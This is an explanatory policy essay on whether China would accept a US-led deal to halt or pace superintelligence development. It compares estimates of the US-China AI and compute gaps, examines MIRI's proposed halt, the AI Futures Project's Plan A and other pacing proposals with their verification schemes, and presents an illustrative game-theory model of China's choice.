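# Would China Accept a US-Led Deal to Stop Superintelligence? The Evidence and Arguments on Each Side

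## The question and where the two countries stand

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying to by training successive frontier models, which are the most capable AI systems of their day. The companies' scarcest input is compute, the computing power needed to train and run these models, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres.

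Some researchers and officials want governments to stop that work before it succeeds. They fear that people could not control a system that outthinks them, or that terrorists could use it, for example to make a biological weapon. They also fear that the first state to have it would gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others.

A stop that bound only American companies would leave China free to keep developing superintelligence. China is the only other country with well-funded laboratories trying to reach the frontier of AI, as Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argued in its policy paper *2028* (2026). Proposals to stop therefore depend on China's agreement, and they would ask a country that is behind in AI to give up its chance of catching up.

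News of the US-China talks can mislead, because since September 2026 the White House has used "Super Intelligence", or SI, to mean AI of every kind. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on the term at their Washington summit that month, according to the White House statement in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two governments also agreed to hold a regular SI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", in the White House wording quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The dialogue is therefore about AI in general and is not a negotiation about superintelligence. White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios wrote that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

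### The gap in models

In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, estimated that the best Chinese models were about eight months behind the best American ones. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined up to then, on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

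To turn the scores into a single measure, CAISI borrowed a method from the design of school and psychological tests. Each model *i* has an unknown ability θᵢ, each task *j* has an unknown difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any difference into a number between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. Fitting these abilities and difficulties to the whole table of results places every model on one scale, on which each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so the American model had more than ten times the odds. The American model that DeepSeek's most resembled was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

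Most other estimates in months are somewhat lower. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put a model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June on a par with GPT-5.2, released the previous December. That is a gap of six months, or four in cyber skills alone. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of model capability, found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A Mozilla report put the lag of Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyberattack skills, and at open-weight models from any country. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives its July estimate as four to seven months, down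 from six to ten through most of 2025.

Percentage estimates of the gap are small, but they evidently come from different tests and do not form a single series. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 gave the top American model a lead of 2.7% in March (Caixin Global, 2026) and concluded that the gap "has effectively closed" (Business Today, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence calculated 6% for June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% and called that the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure for March was lower.

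A percentage gap also shrinks when the tests are easy for both sides. On one public mathematics test in the CAISI evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI wrote, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and they choose which results to advertise. DeepSeek's own selection of tests implied a lag of about two months. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, which is a good reason to prefer its figure, though CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two competitors.

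Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, drew opposite verdicts within about a week. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) said China was apparently "rapidly erasing America's lead". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the model had overturned the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* British and American government testers then published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in their tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Both verdicts can be right, since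 a model may be close to the frontier in general coding and office work but far from it in hacking.

The date of a comparison matters as much as the choice of test. Moonshot released the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, and it scored 55 on a general index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that only one American model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored higher, at 58. American laboratories then released stronger models, and by 4 December the gap to the top closed models had grown to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

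Analysts who agree on models' scores can still disagree on how many months China trails the US. Laboratories release models at irregular intervals, so a Chinese model seldom has exactly the same score as an American one. Counting from the release of the American model that scored just above it gives a shorter gap than counting from the one just below. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 preferred to fit a smooth line through each country's releases and measure the distance between the lines.

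All of these comparisons leave out models that laboratories have built but not released. In the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one commenter said that Anthropic already had its Mythos model in February 2026, while Moonshot had probably released its latest model within a couple of weeks of finishing it. The commenter thought that accounting for this alone raised the estimated gap from under two months to about six. This is an outsider's guess, but unreleased models matter directly for superintelligence, because a laboratory that uses AI to build better AI will use the best model it has, public or not.

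Most of the broad tests of 2026 are consistent with China being four to eight months behind the United States. The claim that China has already caught up is harder to support. Business Today quoted Stanford researchers as writing that the two countries "have traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", but on Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from an American company.

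### The gap in compute

The gap in chips is far wider. Chris McGuire led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, he expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, produces 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Nvidia is only part of the American total, since Google and Amazon also design AI chips.

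McGuire and Anthropic both advocate tighter export controls, the US rules restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Anthropic also competes with Chinese laboratories for customers. Their figures measure production, but Chinese laboratories can use more chips than China makes. They buy some American chips legally, rent others through cloud services and, according to McGuire, obtain smuggled ones. Anthropic quotes a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its rules. China would then have about 9% of the American amount, several times what the production figures alone suggest. None of these figures counts the chips now running in each country.

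Explanations differ for how Chinese laboratories stay within months of the frontier with so few resources. Anthropic credits their talent, but also distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and gaps in the export controls. Bloomberg Intelligence instead stressed that Chinese firms have taken a more efficient approach than American ones, as ChinaTechNews.com reported. CAISI found some support for this. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, though this doesn't prove that it cost less to train.

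If China's position rests on American chips and models, Washington can widen the gap. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible, and McGuire thinks tighter controls could extend the lead from eight months to 18 or 24. If China's position rests on efficiency, the gap may keep closing whatever Washington does. Both expectations seem to exist in China. McGuire writes that China believes it can overcome the gap, while Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories worry about falling further behind because they lack compute. Beijing's decision may depend more on which of these its leaders believe than on the actual size of the gap.

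### What accepting a deal would mean

Whether China would accept a deal involves at least four questions: whether Beijing would discuss one, sign it, comply with it, and stay in it once its position had changed. The answers can differ widely. McGuire, for example, writes that the Chinese government has long sought a dialogue on AI safety, but he thinks it extremely unlikely to agree to anything that would seriously limit its ability to catch up, and unlikely to keep such an agreement if it made one. Someone can accept his first claim while doubting the other two, and a successful summit would not settle whether Beijing would sign, comply or stay.

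China's top leaders would have to decide to sign a deal, but compliance would also require companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and any secret government programme, to change what they do. Compliance also depends on verification, the means by which each side checks that the other is keeping the agreement. If verification is weak, either side may fear a breakout, in which the other leaves the agreement or secretly breaks it and races ahead before anyone can respond.

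Whether China would stay in a deal is a separate question from whether it would sign one, because its reasons for signing may not last. If China signs while it is short of chips, it may see the deal differently after ten years of investment in its own chip industry. The US could also change its mind after an election or a technical breakthrough, and China would have to weigh that before signing.

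The answer also depends on whether the deal calls for a halt or for pacing. A halt would forbid further progress towards superintelligence until the parties had met stated conditions, while pacing would only slow frontier development. A country that is behind cannot catch up while a halt lasts. Under pacing it keeps some chance, and how much depends on whether the rules slow the leader more than the follower.

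Deals also differ in where each country stands when the limits begin. A frozen lead stops both countries where they are and leaves the United States ahead. A parity deal lets China reach the American level before or while limits apply, for instance by capping both countries at a level that American models have already reached. A halt with a frozen lead appears hardest for Beijing to accept, and pacing with parity easiest. Washington probably has the opposite preferences, because parity would end the lead it has spent years defending with export controls.

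How far ahead the US would stay depends on what the deal freezes. If it covers only model capability, China would remain some months behind, by most of the estimates above. If it covers chips, China might be left with a tenth of American compute or less. It could then run far fewer copies of the models the deal allowed than the US could, and it would start well behind if the deal collapsed and the race resumed.

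China should welcome an agreement that stops the leader if China is losing the race, but refuse it if China is gaining on the leader and would have to stop before it caught up.

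## What the proposed agreements would ask of China

Two groups have published detailed proposals for a US-China deal on superintelligence, and they disagree about whether AI should keep advancing while the deal lasts. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, published a draft agreement to halt AI's advance. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A, under which both countries would keep building stronger AI, but slowly and in view of each other. Other proposals are less detailed and would require less of China.

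### MIRI's halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues think neither country can do this alone. If only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and if both countries paused, somebody else might catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The two would therefore have to bring in everyone else by offering security and access to AI infrastructure or, where that failed, by imposing sanctions.

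The main limit is on how much calculation goes into training a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). Training runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor each run, and the agreement would prohibit anything larger. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so Chinese laboratories could no longer use as much calculation to train a model as they already had. American laboratories would face the same cap, which OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would also have exceeded. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better algorithms get more out of the same amount of calculation every year.

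China would also have to bring its AI chips under supervision. The agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these Nvidia AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, which is realistic for training, 16 would take two weeks to reach the lower threshold and about four years to reach the upper one. Small groups could thus do modest work unsupervised but could not realistically train a forbidden model.

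Besides counting chips, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to those in monitored facilities. Intelligence agencies would keep looking for chips elsewhere, using supply-chain records, electricity consumption, challenge inspections (visits that one side demands because it suspects something) and whistleblowers. The agreement gives special support to independent checking by the United States and China. In practice, China would have to tolerate a good deal of American intelligence work against its AI industry, and the United States would have to tolerate the same from China.

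A separate ban would cover research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, because better algorithms could raise capabilities even if nobody trained a larger model. Inspectors would enforce this ban partly by interviewing researchers. It is the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because a few people working on an idea are harder to detect than a large data centre. It may also be the most intrusive part for China, since foreign officials would question Chinese scientists about unpublished work.

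In return, the United States would stop too. Scher and colleagues list among the costs of their agreement that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", which overstates the concession to China. Both countries would train new models under the same cap, set well below what either can train now. But people could keep using existing models, the best of which are American, and the United States has perhaps ten times as many chips to run them on. The deal would therefore bring the two countries close to parity in new models while nearly freezing the American lead in existing ones. Washington's main concession would be giving up the chance to turn its lead into superintelligence.

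China would have a strong position in governing the agreement, at least at first, because it and the United States would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. *Article IV*, draft treaty wording on training that uses the same two thresholds, lets such a council grant exceptions by a two-thirds vote, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. With only two members, both would have to agree, so China could block any exception it disliked. A third member would end that veto, because the United States and an ally could outvote China. China would therefore have good reason to bargain hard over who joined.

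Article IV would require a country that discovered a training run above the thresholds on its territory to report and stop it. The run could resume only with the approval of the treaty's international agency. If a state refused, Scher and colleagues foresee sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the work. These penalties seem designed for smaller countries. Sanctions would hurt China, but the more serious penalty for a Chinese breach would be that the United States resumed racing, with many more chips than China.

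Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though AI progress could weaken it. They write that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist, and they offer a staged version that builds up to the full terms.

### Plan A's shared ceiling

The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a story, *AI 2040*, in which the US and Chinese governments make a deal in 2029, a year before AI would otherwise have taken over all AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The plan is a recommendation, not the project's best guess about the future, but the story tries to show China behaving as it really would. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains that America acts wisely in the story because the writers chose to have it do so, while its rivals still cheat when they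 have a reason to. The project finds China's consent plausible partly because China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

Under the deal, the US and Chinese governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, then locate all existing ones, and finally move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side can audit. Only a few companies design AI chips, including Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few can make them, including TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. To control the supply of new chips, both governments would order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check that they comply.

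China would lose sole control over what Huawei and SMIC produce but would gain a say in where Nvidia's and TSMC's chips go. That looks like a good trade for a country that makes a few per cent as much AI computing power as its rival. Astral Codex Ten calls this step easy, arguing that every relevant factory is in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". That underrates the difficulty of including Taiwan, whose most important company, TSMC, would come under the partial supervision of a government that claims the island as its own.

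Plan A is pacing followed by a halt of uncertain length. From the early 2030s, companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic would train stronger models under a shared capability limit that the US and China would raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s, the companies would pause once their AIs were about as capable as the best human experts. Those AIs would then work on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably do what people intend. If they failed, the pause could continue indefinitely, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo.

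The deal would also promote parity by requiring frontier training centres to publish their model designs, training methods and safety techniques, though customers' conversations would stay private. The AI Futures Project expects dozens of companies around the world to reach the frontier as a result. Chinese laboratories are some months behind, so they would at first learn more from American publications than American laboratories would from theirs. But they would also lose the right to keep their own discoveries secret, which would matter more as they caught up.

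Plan A would probably also require China to give up its open-weight strategy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the plan, points out that Plan A would ban new advanced open-weight models because people could run them outside the monitored data centres. Kokotajlo replied that the plan "would still work OK" without the ban. Chinese negotiators could take that to mean the ban is negotiable.

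Later stages would require much more of China. Astral Codex Ten notes that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would grow about ninefold in ten years. To prevent a race for growth, countries would limit themselves to one doubling a year and confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitored. The limit would protect whichever country grew more slowly, but the monitoring would extend foreign inspection from data centres to the most productive parts of the economy. Around 2040, once everyone was sure that the AIs were aligned, the two governments would give them control over the use of nuclear weapons, while human leaders continued to set day-to-day policy. The prospect of this handover might reasonably make a Chinese official hesitate to sign even the first stage.

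MIRI's proposal would ban much of the research that Plan A would publish. In the comments under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that open publication would help somebody find a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted secrecy laws instead, with China and the United States each stationing officials in the other's laboratories. Another reader pointed out that both governments would then learn of any such method, and each could use it without the other knowing. A member of the project's team answered that restricting what researchers say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter rules if there were the political will for them. The team also regards a long shutdown as a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

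### How inspectors would check

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, Astral Codex Ten reports. Most of these chips are hard to hide because they sit in data centres that can be as large as a small city and use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Sales records would help to trace chips held elsewhere. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. He estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

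These numbers are forecasts by people who recommend the plan, and nobody has yet tried such a count. An error rate low enough to reassure Washington may also still worry Beijing. If America had ten times as many chips as China and each country hid 1.5% of its own, China's hidden chips would equal 0.15% of America's total, while America's hidden chips would equal 15% of China's total.

The team argues that hidden chips would be too few to matter for a long time. It calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of a country's compute would need more than a decade to reach runaway AI improvement and a decisive advantage. That margin shrinks as chips and algorithms improve, which is one reason Plan A doesn't aim for a permanent halt. Its designers want to get what they need from the deal within a decade or two.

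Inspectors must find the chips and also know what the chips are doing. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, separates two tasks. Inference-only verification shows that chips are only running permitted models that have already been trained, for instance to answer questions. Training verification shows that any training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP, and is arguably harder.

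One method for the easier task is sampled recomputation. Equipment records what goes into and comes out of the chips, and inspectors pick some of these records at random and run the same calculation again on separate machines. If the permitted model really produced the output, the second run gives the same result. Inspectors need to repeat only a small share of the work. If they check a fraction *f* of all computations and an operator has slipped in *k* forbidden ones, the chance of catching at least one is

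P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

provided that the choice is random and that a repeat run always exposes a false record. With one computation in every thousand checked, an operator who ran 1,000 forbidden ones would be caught 63% of the time, and one who ran 5,000 would be caught more than 99% of the time. Training a large model takes an enormous number of computations, so even light sampling could deter it on monitored chips. Inspectors could also use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets an operator prove that a calculation followed the agreed rules without revealing the data in it.

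AI 2040 proposes to start with inference-only checks and add verified training later, as Lui notes. Plan A depends on continued training under a ceiling, so it would eventually need the training checks, which are harder. A complete stop on training needs only the inference-only checks, though MIRI's draft would also have to monitor medium-sized runs. Plan A would probably appeal more to Beijing than a complete stop, but it would be harder to verify.

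Neither kind of checking is ready to use. Astral Codex Ten estimated in July 2026 that the technology was one to two years away. David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to restart. David is not an expert and used AI for much of the research, but this judgement agrees with the timetable that Plan A's supporters give. MIRI's draft also relies on tools that engineers have yet to develop. These are tamper-resistant controls on the chips, which would reduce the need for inspectors.

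China's security services would presumably object that inspectors could steal secrets, and Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. The risk depends largely on who controls the machine that repeats the calculations. If the inspecting country does, it can see exactly which program ran, but it may also learn how the model works or what users typed. Giving the host control keeps the secrets safer but gives inspectors less reason to trust the result.

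*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, describes a possible compromise. Monitoring devices would disclose only what both sides had agreed beforehand, and confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. Engineers could in principle assemble the system from off-the-shelf parts and fit it to existing chips. Inspectors would still have to enter the site to check the wiring and the guards, but they would not have to look inside the chips. If the system worked, China would have to let Americans into its data centres but could keep its models secret.

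Plan A would make frontier research public anyway, so the secrets at stake would mainly be users'. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments could read nearly everything that people and companies asked of AI. According to the essay, the plan would allow a firm guarantee that companies keep no user data, but only for computing equal to 100,000 H100s worldwide. Computing equal to a further 100 million H100s would carry a weaker guarantee, and computing equal to another 100 billion would carry none. If those limits were filled, about 99.9% of the computing would have no guarantee. Kokotajlo answered that the plan would still work with far more private use, and that surveillance would probably be worse without a deal, with fewer companies and countries controlling the best AI. The essay is concerned with citizens' freedom, but Beijing would more likely object to having American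 monitoring equipment close to the data of Chinese companies and ministries.

### Disputes, and the power to destroy data centres

Chips would keep accumulating during a slowdown. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if the deal collapsed after some years, the race would resume with perhaps ten or even 100 times as much compute as before, and would go faster than if nobody had signed anything. Plan A therefore provides for the destruction of data centres built since the deal. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new centres. Alternatively, each could build its new centres in a third country within its rival's reach, such as Mongolia for American centres and Canada for Chinese ones. The rival could then destroy them without bloodshed and without attacking the other's own territory. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine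 of mutually assured destruction.

The aim is to put both sides back roughly where they stood before the deal. China would again have a large disadvantage in chips. But the arrangement would favour China in one respect, because it would keep what it had learned from years of published American research and so would probably restart closer to the frontier than it was when it signed.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes, which leaves a gap between ordinary disagreement and this ultimate penalty. The essay cites an episode from the scenario in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, while American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban if the United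 States accepts one too. Elsewhere in the scenario, nations settle such matters by majority, "weighted by bargaining clout".

The essay argues that agreements normally replace such tests of strength with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is meant to do. Governments would hesitate to expose their economies to a rival without knowing how they could settle a dispute before it became ruinous. The essay suggests that the lack of a dispute procedure is probably not an oversight, because one that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. Two members can deadlock, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

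Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had chosen well. He invited the critic to propose something better and said the team would adopt it if it worked. He wrote that even a loose arrangement of open research and mutual vulnerability would be a significant improvement on the present race.

That may be true, but a government still would not know what it was signing. MIRI's draft is slightly better here because it has a default. A country needs an exception to train above the limit, and if the council deadlocks, the prohibition stands. China would dislike some of the results but could predict them. In Plan A's dispute over continual learning, no rule settles in advance whether the Chinese company may continue while the two presidents argue.

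In reply to Kokotajlo, the critic also objected that a government could use the power to wreck data centres for purposes unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, Beijing could gain by destroying everyone's chips. Chinese leaders might fear that an unstable American president would use the power on impulse. The critic wrote that the danger from this power would be concrete and definite from the day of signing, whereas the risk of AI takeover is diffuse and uncertain.

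The critic also thinks the nuclear analogy fails on detection. Radar can detect missiles in flight, and each side knows the other can see them, but warnings about dangerous AI would have to come from experts who often disagree. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that nuclear deterrence rests on forces that can survive a first strike and hit back. Data centres, by contrast, are valuable and easy to destroy, so in a crisis or false alarm each side might feel pressure to act before it lost the chance. Friedman also objects to treating Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, because they are sovereign countries with their own interests.

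Both objections matter a great deal to whether China would sign, but less to the rest of Plan A, because a government could in principle accept joint audits and a shared ceiling without the kill switches. Without them, though, the race would be faster and more dangerous if the deal failed.

### Pacing plans and conditional treaties

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but called for a slowdown in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out his proposed legislation for frontier laboratories. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and let evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company whose new model was much stronger than its last would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

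Legislation of this kind would bind only American companies unless Beijing adopted similar rules. If it did not, American companies would be delayed two or three months at each large step, and China could close part of its four-to-eight-month lag without signing anything. If both countries waited equally long at each step, the gap would stay about the same.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes slowing AI companies by limiting the share of their compute that goes to research into more capable AI. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute between that research, safety work and customers, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In one illustration, research into more capable AI falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway improvement in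 AI by a year. They don't think a year is enough, and they want governments to use it to prepare Plan A, which they helped write, or a halt like MIRI's.

Joining such a scheme would require China to open its companies' computing records to auditors, a smaller demand than admitting inspectors to every data centre. But a percentage cap would preserve the balance of power, because a country with ten times as much compute would still have ten times as much for research after both had cut to 15%. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on any single training run is the same for every country, so it would take more away from the one that could train larger models.

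Under a conditional treaty, the parties would agree now on a danger threshold, such as an AI's ability to carry out AI research without human help, but the limits would apply only once models came near it. Beijing would give up the least by signing this kind of deal, because Chinese laboratories could keep working until then.

China's later position would depend on how the agreement defined the threshold. If every country could advance to the same level of capability, China could catch up, making it a parity deal. But if all countries had to stop once the first model approached the threshold, the leading country would keep its lead. China would also have to trust the United States to report the capabilities of its unreleased models, or obtain the right to test them. The limits would take effect just when the leading country was closest to superintelligence and had the most to gain from breaking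 its promise.

| Proposal | What China gives up | What China gets | What it opens to inspection | If China cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research towards superintelligence | The United States stops too; a founding seat on the council | Chips, data centres and researchers | Order to stop, sanctions, disruption of the project; the race may resume |
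| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Sole control of its chip supply; research secrets; advances above the ceiling | American research; a say over all new chips; the same ceiling as the United States | Chips, chip factories and data centres; later, high-growth zones | The deal may collapse, and with it the data centres built since signing |
| Amodei's legislation | Nothing, unless it adopts similar rules | Possibly a smaller gap | Nothing | Does not apply |
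| Conditional treaty | Nothing until models near the threshold, then further advances | Time to catch up, if the cap is the same for all | Its most capable models, for testing | Depends on the terms agreed |

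## When a weaker rival gains from stopping

Supporters of a deal often argue that China has more reason to want one than the United States does, because whoever is losing a race gains most from calling it off. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue by Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter of a pause makes this argument but admits that China might still refuse. The supporter says Washington should make the offer anyway and prepare a framework that both governments could use if a "warning shot", such as a serious AI accident, made them more willing. Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project also argues that whichever side is losing ground has the stronger motive to agree.

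He was answering *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, which doubts each step of the argument. The American lead may shrink. Even if it lasts, AI may not advance fast enough for an eight-month lead to bring dominance in everything. And even if it does, Chinese leaders may not see the danger in time. In any of these cases, Beijing would have little reason to accept an invasive agreement for the sake of its own survival. The critique also lists technologies in which China leads, including batteries, solar panels, industrial robots and power plants, and questions whether such a confident country would decide within a few years that it needed rescuing.

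Kokotajlo conceded that his argument would be much weaker if China caught up, or if it failed to realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he added that the United States would then be more likely to want a deal. This is true, but it also creates a difficulty for his side. News that China is catching up makes Washington more interested in a deal and Beijing less interested, and news that China is falling behind does the reverse. A deal requires both governments to want it, and the falling-behind argument can explain only why one of them would at any given time.

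### An illustrative model of China's choice

A small model shows which beliefs matter most. Its numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these quantities.

If China races, there is a chance *r* of a catastrophe, which is worth 0 to everyone. If no catastrophe happens, China wins with probability *p*, which is worth *W*, or comes second, which is worth *L*. Racing is then worth

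(1 − r)[pW + (1 − p)L]

If China signs, the deal is worth *S* as long as it holds. There is a chance *b* that it breaks and leaves China second. Signing is then worth

(1 − b)S + bL

Suppose that W = 100, L = 10 and b = 0.2, and that S is 40 for a parity deal and 25 for a frozen lead. A parity deal is then worth 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34, and a frozen lead is worth 22. The value of racing depends on what China believes about its chances and the danger.

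| China's beliefs | Racing | Parity deal | Frozen lead | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to lose, low danger (p = 0.2, r = 0.1) | 25.2 | 34 | 22 | Accept parity, refuse a frozen lead |
| Even race, low danger (p = 0.5, r = 0.1) | 49.5 | 34 | 22 | Refuse both |
| Even race, high danger (p = 0.5, r = 0.5) | 27.5 | 34 | 22 | Accept parity, refuse a frozen lead |

With r at 0.1, China accepts parity if it puts its chance of winning below about 31%, but accepts a frozen lead only if it puts that chance below about 16%. The falling-behind argument therefore supports a parity deal over a fairly wide range of beliefs, but supports a frozen lead only if China sees little chance of winning. If China expects an even race, it accepts parity only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 38%.

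Trust matters less to a country that thinks it is losing. At p = 0.2, a parity deal is better for China than racing until the chance that the deal breaks reaches 49%. If the deal breaks, China comes second, which is what it expected from racing anyway.

If China believes that a lead of months is not decisive, coming second is more bearable, so L rises. With L at 30 and p at 0.2, racing is worth 39.6 and a parity deal 38, so China narrowly refuses. But the same belief also makes winning worth less. With W reduced to 70, racing is worth 34.2, and China accepts again. The reply that China could catch up is therefore the stronger objection, because a higher p always favours racing.

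Some writers think that states would race even if they expected disaster. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but fear the other's victory more. Everyone shares the risk of extinction, the essay argues, but only the winner gets the prize. In the model, coming second is then worse than catastrophe. If L = −100 and p and r are both 0.5, racing is worth 0. A parity deal with a 20% chance of breaking is worth 12, so China signs, but one with a 50% chance of breaking is worth −30, so it races. Fear of defeat therefore gives China a reason to refuse an unreliable deal, and certainly a reason not to stop alone, but it makes a reliable deal more attractive. American talk of domination could have both effects, because it could lower L and also raise China's estimate of b, the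 chance that the deal breaks.

The model leaves out the United States, which must also agree. Suppose its payoffs are the same, it too expects to come second if the deal breaks, and its chance of winning is 1 − p. When p is 0.2, racing is worth 73.8 to the United States, far more than the 40 it would get from a parity deal that was certain to hold. With r at 0.1, each country accepts parity only if its own chance of winning is below 0.31. China therefore accepts only if p is below 0.31, and the United States only if p is above 0.69, so no value of p leads both to accept. A higher risk of catastrophe can change that. If r is 0.4 and the race is even, racing is worth 33 to each country, and both should sign.

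Other omissions make the deal look better or worse than it is. The model assumes that a deal prevents catastrophe, though a secret project or a third country might still cause one. It assumes that a broken deal always leaves China second, though China might break the deal itself and win. It also treats China as a single decision-maker that chooses once, on fixed beliefs, though p, r and b would change during the years a deal was meant to last.

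### Promises that nobody can enforce

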